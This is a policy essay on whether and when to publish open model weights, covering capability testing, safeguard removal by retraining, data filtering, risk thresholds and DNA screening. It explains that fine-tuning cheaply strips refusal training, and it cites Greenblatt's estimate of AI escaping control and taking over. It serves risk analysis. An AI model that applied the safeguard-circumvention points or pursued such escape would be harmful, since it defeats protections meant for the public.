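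AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. In the assessment, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

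These evaluations also show how hard it is for outsiders to test a model fully before its release. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes could run only a selection of tests, and they based their overall score for its cyber capability on a single benchmark. CAISI (2026) fully assessed GLM-5.2 but finished 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI notes that Z.ai had not reported any cyber benchmark results of its own. Outsiders can test a model most freely when they have its weights, but by then everyone else usually has them too. A developer could avoid this by giving an institute the weights privately before release.

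Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model after GLM-5.2, by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. CAISI took about a week longer than that to evaluate GLM-5.2.

Most developers do less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numbered series of evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met practices 1 to 4, and most met none.

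Developers often publish refusal rates, but these describe only the unmodified model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a refusal rate of 88.9% for harmful requests, counting answers that steer the user elsewhere as refusals. Refusals are also a poor guide to biological danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test, SPIKE-Bench, in which language models' refusals poorly predicted the risk scores of the protein sequences they generated.

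### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test shows that a model can reach a certain score with the tools, training and number of attempts that the testers gave it. Somebody else may get more out of the same weights. Write C for the score in the test and C* for the best score anyone could achieve while the model remains in use. Then

C ≤ C*

because the testers' own method is one of those that anyone could use.

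Better software can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. The network simulation requires a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps, and AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long task going. If the length of the task was the problem, software that helps a model keep track of its work might get it further. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

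Further training can raise the score too. Reflection found that Beam's capabilities kept improving, with "no sign of a plateau", as more computing power went into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. This suggests that Reflection stopped before the model reached the limit of what it could learn, and anyone with the weights can continue training it. An attacker would also care about only one subject, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a small, specialised model routinely beats a large general one within a narrow field, at a fraction of the cost.

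Attackers can also simply try more often. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Attempts are getting cheaper as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, so the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts. Extra attempts help less in biology, because a novice may not be able to tell which of ten plans is the good one and each laboratory attempt can take weeks.

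Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a model may do well on a test because its training data contained similar questions. Its score is a lower bound on how it will do with questions of that kind, but may overstate how it would do with an unfamiliar problem. Retraining can also damage a model, so modified copies are not always better. A developer can correct for familiar questions by writing new ones, but cannot test with tools that do not exist yet.

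Guerra describes the available evaluations as "snapshots", because it is very hard to test the whole path to an attack.

### How long an upper estimate lasts

A developer can reply that it needs to know only what attackers will realistically achieve, not C*. Most attackers have far less skill, data and computing power than a leading AI company. Few have the million-dollar computing budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed in their worst-case test of gpt-oss, so the specially trained copy's score should be higher than nearly any attacker could reach at the time.

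This is a good argument about the day of release if the developer is better at modifying the model than any group that might modify and republish it. The most capable such group could be a company with no harmful purpose that wants a better biology assistant.

A pre-release estimate of what a modified model can do becomes outdated as better methods and tools become public. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are removing the need for expertise, because an attacker can have one do the engineering needed to get around a safeguard, leaving cost as the main barrier.

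Nobody appears to have measured how long an estimate of what a modified model can do stays accurate. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea, because a developer can use its best private models to help with the test, and attackers will only later be able to download models of similar ability. In cyber tasks, that lag is now 4 to 7 months. If biology is similar, a developer might reasonably rely on its estimate for about half a year, and should then repeat the test with newer tools. The second test would show how far off the first estimate was, which would help with the next model.

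An outdated estimate may do little harm if better open-weight models have appeared in the meantime. By late 2026, an attacker had little reason to spend money improving gpt-oss when Kimi K3 was available. But if a release rule succeeds in getting developers to hold back their more dangerous models, attackers will have more reason to improve older ones, and the estimates for those older models will have to stay accurate for longer.

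### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to make later changes less useful by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. Data filtering therefore takes place before pretraining, roughly as follows:

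1. The developer decides which subjects are hazardous.
2. A quick automated check goes through every document and picks out the suspicious ones.
3. A slower and more accurate check examines those documents, and the developer removes the ones it flags.
4. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.
5. Testers check that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge and still performs well on other subjects. They then retrain a copy on hazardous material to see how much of the knowledge comes back.

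In the best-known test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological risk. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* reports that the filtered models did little better than random guessing on tests of hazardous biological knowledge, while retaining their general abilities. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

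The researchers then retrained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text related to biological risk, which is very roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models still scored well below an unfiltered model. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes far more material and effort than removing refusals.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous material supplied at the time of use, for example through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their own models. Filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts producing something harmful. But none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with such material.

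This limit matters a great deal for a public-sources baseline, which assumes that the attacker can already search the literature. A filtered model may contain almost no information about a pathogen and still help a novice understand papers found in a search. A developer who tests the model without a search tool would miss this help. Filtering offers more protection when the facts removed are rare or hard to find, since the attacker would have to find them before the model could use them.

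### Whether filtering works on larger models

*Deep Ignorance* used small models, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. A hypothetical example shows why they might. A developer has a billion documents, one million of them hazardous. Its filter catches 99% of the hazardous documents, leaving 10,000, and wrongly removes 2% of the rest.

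| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 990,000 | about 20,000,000 |
| Left in the training data | 10,000 | about 979,000,000 |

The filter removes about 20 harmless documents, many of them probably ordinary medicine and biology, for every hazardous one. It also leaves 10,000 hazardous documents. Even if a small model learns little from those, a larger one might learn a good deal. A stricter filter would miss fewer hazardous documents but remove more harmless ones. The developer may not discover that its filter was too strict or too loose until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

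Results from other studies are mixed. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, cite further work in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge related to biological risk, as well as a finding by Wallace and colleagues that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The details of each filter seem to matter, but developers often don't report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another failed.

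Casper and colleagues infer from the successful cases that filtering lasts better when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering than when they remove a narrow topic or try to change a habit such as rudeness. But removing a whole field of biology would make the model much less useful to medical researchers. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model might work out dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents, which no filter of this kind would prevent.

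### Safeguards that try to survive retraining

Other methods leave the knowledge in the model but make it harder to recover. Researchers usually measure how well these methods work by counting the training steps (small adjustments to the weights) needed to restore the dangerous ability. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails within a few steps, while TAR, which trains a model in advance to withstand harmful retraining, lasts for hundreds.

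That is a large increase in steps, but the added cost to an attacker may be small. If 100 steps cost $10, a safeguard that lasts 1,000 steps raises the cost to only $100. The number of steps also depends on the data and settings the testers chose, and a different attack may need fewer. A developer that relies on such a safeguard should therefore report the money and working time needed for the cheapest successful attack its testers found.

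Other research changes how models behave by adding to their training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers added more text about AI systems that behave well, and misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Most of the benefit remained when they added the text only in the last tenth of training. This may make a model less likely to do harm of its own accord, but it does not remove any biological knowledge, so it protects much less against a user who is trying to obtain that knowledge.

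Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. Guerra is also unsure whether anybody will ever build a fully tamper-resistant model, though she adds that closed models can be tampered with too. A developer can therefore claim that a safeguard raises the effort needed for an attack to some tested level, but not that it makes the model incapable of harm.

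### The margin a release rule needs

Because C is a lower bound, a developer that compares C directly with a limit will sometimes publish a model that later exceeds it. The simplest correction is a safety margin. If L is the limit and M the margin, the developer may publish only when

C + M ≤ L

The European code of practice already calls for companies to leave such a margin. The margin has to cover chance errors in the test, the difference between the proxy test and the real task, and the gains people will make with later tools and training. Statisticians can estimate the chance errors from the test itself, and human trials give some idea of how proxy tests differ from real tasks.

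Later gains are harder to estimate, but regulators could learn from the past by retesting older open-weight models each year with the best current tools and recording how much the scores had risen. If ten such models had gained between 3 and 18 points over two years, with an average of 9, and chance errors could add 4 points, the margin would be 13 points based on the average gain and 22 based on the largest. With a limit of 60, a new model could score up to 47 using the first margin or 38 using the second. Neither figure accounts for the difference between the proxy test and real work.

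The three release rules do not all need the same margin. In the hypothetical case below, 10% of novices succeed with public sources alone. On release day, 26% succeed with the best model already available and 30% with the new one. Two years later, better software has raised these figures to 36% and 42%, while the figure for public sources alone is still 10%.

| Rule | Figure on release day | Figure two years later | Underestimate |
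|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sources baseline | 20 points of uplift | 32 points | 12 points |
| Existing-models baseline | 4 points of uplift | 6 points | 2 points |
| Fixed limit | 30% succeed | 42% succeed | 12 points |

Under an existing-models baseline, most of the error cancels out because the new software improves both models. This helps a developer like Meta, which compared its Code World Model with other open-weight models before release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model performed at or below the level of Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick on biology and chemistry tests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. That conclusion can still hold when tools improve, as long as they help all four models about equally and not just the new one. The smaller margin doesn't make the world any safer, however, because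 42% of novices succeed two years later whichever rule the developer used.

Under any of the rules, a developer can justify a smaller margin by testing more rigorously before release. A worst-case fine-tuning test measures some of the gains that users would make after release, and for a filtered model it should include a search tool. A developer that tests only the release version has to cover all of those gains with the margin and may not know how large they are. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the specially trained copy of gpt-oss scored more than 20 points above the release version, so a 20-point margin would have been too small.

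## How much added risk is tolerable when release is permanent

A developer that has run a worst-case test and added a margin for later tools has an estimate of uplift. To decide whether to release the model, someone also has to set how many extra deaths would be tolerable and estimate how many deaths would occur without the release.

### The limit in an invented example

The limit worked out earlier for a ratio was 1 + T/B, where T is the extra yearly harm that the developer will tolerate and B is the yearly harm expected anyway. B is N × p0 × h, or attempts times the chance of success times the harm of a success. A model with an uplift ratio of u adds N × p0 × h × (u − 1) a year, so the highest acceptable ratio is

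u = 1 + T / (N × p0 × h)

As an invented example, suppose that people make 10 attempts a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills a million people. That gives 10,000 expected deaths a year before the release, so a developer that tolerates 100 more a year can accept a release that multiplies expected deaths by at most 1.01. If the chance of success is 1 in a million instead, expected deaths before the release fall to 10 a year, and the same developer can accept a multiple of up to 11.

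No feasible trial could confirm that a model stays below a limit of 1.01. If 20% of novices complete a proxy task with public sources, researchers would need about 630,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20.2%. A limit of 11 is much easier to check. In the 2025 laboratory trial, even the top of the interval for a typical task was 2.62. The same trial result could therefore clear a model under one value of p0 and fall far short of clearing it under the other, and the trial can't show which value is right.

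Using the difference instead of the ratio doesn't avoid the problem, because in both cases the tolerated difference is T / (N × h), or 1 in 100,000, which is far too small to measure. A regulator has to combine a ratio from a proxy task with an estimate of the threat, and in this example the limit depends much more on the threat estimate than on the trial.

### An estimate of the threat

The most detailed public attempt at a threat estimate comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning groups of up to five people, who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

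- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti took the values from case studies, forecasting surveys and interviews. He estimated a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. A tolerance of 100 extra deaths a year then gives these limits:

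| Expected deaths a year before release | Highest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|
| 146 | 1.68 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 |
| 35,000 | 1.003 |

The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 for a typical task would pass only in the first row, and even there part of its interval lies above the limit. It is also a ratio for one task, not a whole attack. The figure of 2,000 is the median of Righetti's simulations, but a rule based on expected harm should use the average. The average is higher when the range is this lopsided, so the middle row is probably too lenient.

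The amount of added risk a developer will tolerate matters as much as the threat, and no experiment can determine it. Righetti calculates that 12,000 extra deaths a year, valued at about $8.75 million per life, would amount to about $100 billion in harm and meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In the middle row, a developer that tolerated anything below that level could accept a ratio of almost 7, while one that tolerated 100 extra deaths a year could accept at most 1.05.

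Those 12,000 deaths come from a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11% and helps people write workable attack plans. Righetti estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000. Graduates become eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but an epidemic becomes only seven times as likely. This is because trained biologists, who account for roughly 70% of the original risk if one multiplies his central values, gain much less from the AI model.

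Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates. Their median for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. They had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some reviewers also gave ranges that did not overlap.

### More attempts, more groups and more years

The basic formula holds the number of attempts fixed. If a model also multiplies attempts by v, the added harm becomes

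N × p0 × h × (u × v − 1)

In the hypothetical case with 10 expected deaths a year, a model with a ratio of 5 adds 40 deaths, which is within the tolerance. If it also triples the number of attempts, it adds 140, which exceeds the tolerance. In the case with 10,000 expected deaths, one extra attempt every ten years uses up the tolerance, even if the model gives the attacker no real help. The model's reputation for helping might be enough to cause that attempt.

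Righetti assumed that graduates would be twice as willing to try once AI made success more likely. In his model, the increases in willingness and laboratory success multiply. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to 1 in a million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000 a year, but uplift trials measure only the change in laboratory success.

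A single value of u also hides differences between groups of attackers. Trained people's chance of success may rise by a smaller ratio than novices' but by more percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each group. The invented figures below show the effect on expected deaths, assuming each successful attack kills a million people.

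| Group | Attempts a year | p0 | Ratio | Deaths a year before release | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 9 | 0.00001 | 5 | 90 | 360 |
| A trained team | 1 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 5,000 | 500 |

A trial with novices would report a fivefold gain and miss more than half of the added harm.

The formula gives harm per year, but published weights keep circulating. If a model adds 100 deaths a year for ten years, the total is 1,000. A developer that will tolerate only 100 deaths over those ten years can accept 10 a year, which lowers the two limits in the first example from 1.01 to 1.001 and from 11 to 2. The total is smaller if an equally helpful model would soon have appeared anyway, and larger if new tools make the old weights more useful. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it after the first bad year, so the same yearly limit commits it to accepting far fewer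 deaths in total.

### Greenblatt's estimate and the benefits of release

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would lead to about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. He called the figure quite uncertain.

Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thought the models would add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. Exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths, so his total implies either about 0.3 points or some allowance for worse pandemics. His total is roughly eight times the increase in Righetti's scenario, partly because Greenblatt did not limit himself to lone wolves.

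He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits could match it. People could still use the same models through a hosted service, so only the benefits beyond hosted access count in favor of publishing the weights. He estimated that those benefits would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% to match the damage.

Even so, he thought the benefits of release probably outweighed the deaths, because release could help prevent highly capable AI systems from one day escaping human control and taking over. He put the chance of that happening at about 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies work on prevention by retraining models, studying their internal workings and using versions that don't refuse. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

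The result depends heavily on his estimate of that larger danger. He expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Three years of open release at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 300,000 people, so release would save as many lives as it took if it reduced the larger toll by about one part in 5,000. For somebody who expects a thousandth as many deaths from AI, release would have to prevent nearly a fifth of them, and it is hard to believe that any research done with a few open models would do that.

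The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Greenblatt accepted that open weights could speed up general AI progress, which he thought was probably harmful. He also conceded that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. This last point seems the most serious objection, since vetted researchers could do much of the same work without a public release.

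Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases. He considered it aggressive for a company to make one unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He also thought open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI or weapons research. A developer can't use his argument to justify open releases in general, because most of the people who would die in an attack are not the ones weighing the benefits.

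### Doubts about the figures

Anterola and colleagues explain why they gave no numerical limit for biology. An analyst of cyberattacks can check estimates of N, P and h against thousands of recorded incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the recorded N is close to zero, and nobody has observed a complete success, so any value for h is a guess. Panels of experts can attach ranges to their opinions, but nobody can check those ranges against data.

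A risk model can have the wrong structure as well as the wrong values. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage assumes that failure at one stage ends the attempt, but Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages have several possible routes. If each of two independent routes has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a model that counts only one route understates the risk.

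*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a larger objection, that many AI risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated". An analyst cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe they have not thought of. Righetti's model covers one kind of attack in depth, and he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

Estimates of what AI can do also become outdated quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 specialists predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later tests showed that it already had.

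These criticisms rule out presenting a limit such as 1.05 as a scientific finding. A regulator must still decide how much added harm to accept, because any limit on the ratio implies a tolerance. A rule that allows models to double the chance of success accepts added harm equal to B, or 146 extra deaths a year at the bottom of Righetti's range and 35,000 at the top. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that uplift studies are common in this field because reliable estimates of likelihood are lacking. A company that reports only uplift has still made an assumption about likelihood without disclosing it.

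### How far DNA screening raises the limit

Better defences reduce B, which lets a developer accept more uplift for the same tolerance. Screening DNA orders lowers p0 by stopping some attackers from getting material. It can also lower u, because a model's help in getting material is worth less when suppliers check every order. Both effects depend on how many suppliers take part.

Firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen orders voluntarily, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a matching estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. These figures overstate the protection screening provides because they measure volume, most of which goes to large suppliers, while an attacker needs only one willing supplier of any size.

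IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) therefore sets its targets as shares of companies. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to be able to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. They based their case on a model of an attacker who may give up, get caught or try again. In that model, patchy coverage achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50% to 60% of companies screen.

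A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects a release limit. Suppose attackers choose suppliers at random, screening catches 90% of harmful orders, and half of the attackers it stops try again. The first row repeats the earlier case of 10,000 expected deaths a year and a tolerance of 100.

| Suppliers that screen | Attackers who get material | Expected deaths a year | Highest acceptable ratio |
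|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 | 1.010 |
| 20% | 90% | 9,010 | 1.011 |
| 50% | 71% | 7,100 | 1.014 |
| 80% | 44% | 4,380 | 1.023 |
| All | 18% | 1,820 | 1.055 |

In this example, screening at 80% coverage would save thousands of lives but would barely change which models a developer may publish. To raise the limit to 1.5, defences would have to prevent 98% of the expected deaths.

Real attackers may do better or worse than if they chose suppliers at random. ChinaTalk warns that one badly regulated supplier could undo the work of all the others. IFP disagrees and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The comparison holds only while attackers don't know which suppliers screen. The American policy of November 2026 may reduce that uncertainty,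 because buyers with federal grants have to know which suppliers have certificates.

That policy also leaves out the buyers who matter most in Righetti's scenario, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. NTI notes that the policy encourages suppliers to apply it to all orders but has no way to enforce this, and that a later administration could revise it. NTI wants a wider law that combines two bills already in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The heads of leading AI companies and American DNA manufacturers called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

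An American screening law would still not cover most of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA. IFP counts about 25% of them in the United States and 33% in China. ChinaTalk reports that China has no mandatory national screening system either, although some of its largest suppliers screen orders.

A 2025 study in *Science* found that AI design tools could rework sequences of concern so that screening software missed them. The software's developers have since issued patches. Monrad and colleagues, who include an author of the IFP guide, wrote in November 2026 that recent technical advances had already forced them to change their strategy, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

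### Raising a limit and lowering one

A regulator could make screening a condition of release, for example by allowing models with a certain uplift only after a given share of the world's suppliers pass independent tests. As coverage grew, developers could publish models they had earlier withheld. The condition would give AI companies a reason to support screening and tie the limit to something inspectors can measure, unlike N or h.

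The weights may outlast the defences. The order behind the 2024 American screening framework, for example, was rescinded within a year. If a government abandons its screening rules, or new methods defeat the screening software, the regulator can lower the limit for the next model but not for those already in circulation. A cautious regulator would therefore count only defences likely to last as long as the weights remain useful. A law that covers all suppliers deserves more credit than an executive policy, and a voluntary promise deserves very little.

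Defences that reduce h would be more durable, but they take longer to build. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate Covid-19 vaccine coverage, even though the vaccination campaign was the fastest in history. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls outbreak detection "too reactive". A regulator that raises its limit because such defences are on the way accepts the risk in the years before they arrive.

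It is safer to start with a low tolerance and raise it later, since a developer can still publish a model it has withheld. Suppose, with invented figures again, that B is equally likely to be 10 or 10,000 deaths a year, and that a model doubles the chance of success. Publishing it adds B deaths a year, an average of 5,005. If the model would also save 6,000 lives a year through medical research, publishing now saves a net 995 lives a year on average.

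Suppose a year's work would reveal the true value of B. The developer could wait, and publish only if B turned out to be 10. Waiting loses an average of 995 lives in the first year, but then saves an average of 2,995 lives a year, because the developer avoids the half of cases in which release does great harm. Waiting is better here even though immediate release looked worthwhile.

The argument for waiting a year fails if researchers learn nothing in that time, and some of the inputs to B may never become clear. They can test suppliers, repeat an uplift trial with newer models and record how much retraining adds to old ones, but a year won't be enough to find out how many people would attempt an attack that almost nobody has attempted. A developer that waits should be able to name the measurement it is waiting for and the result that would lead it to publish.
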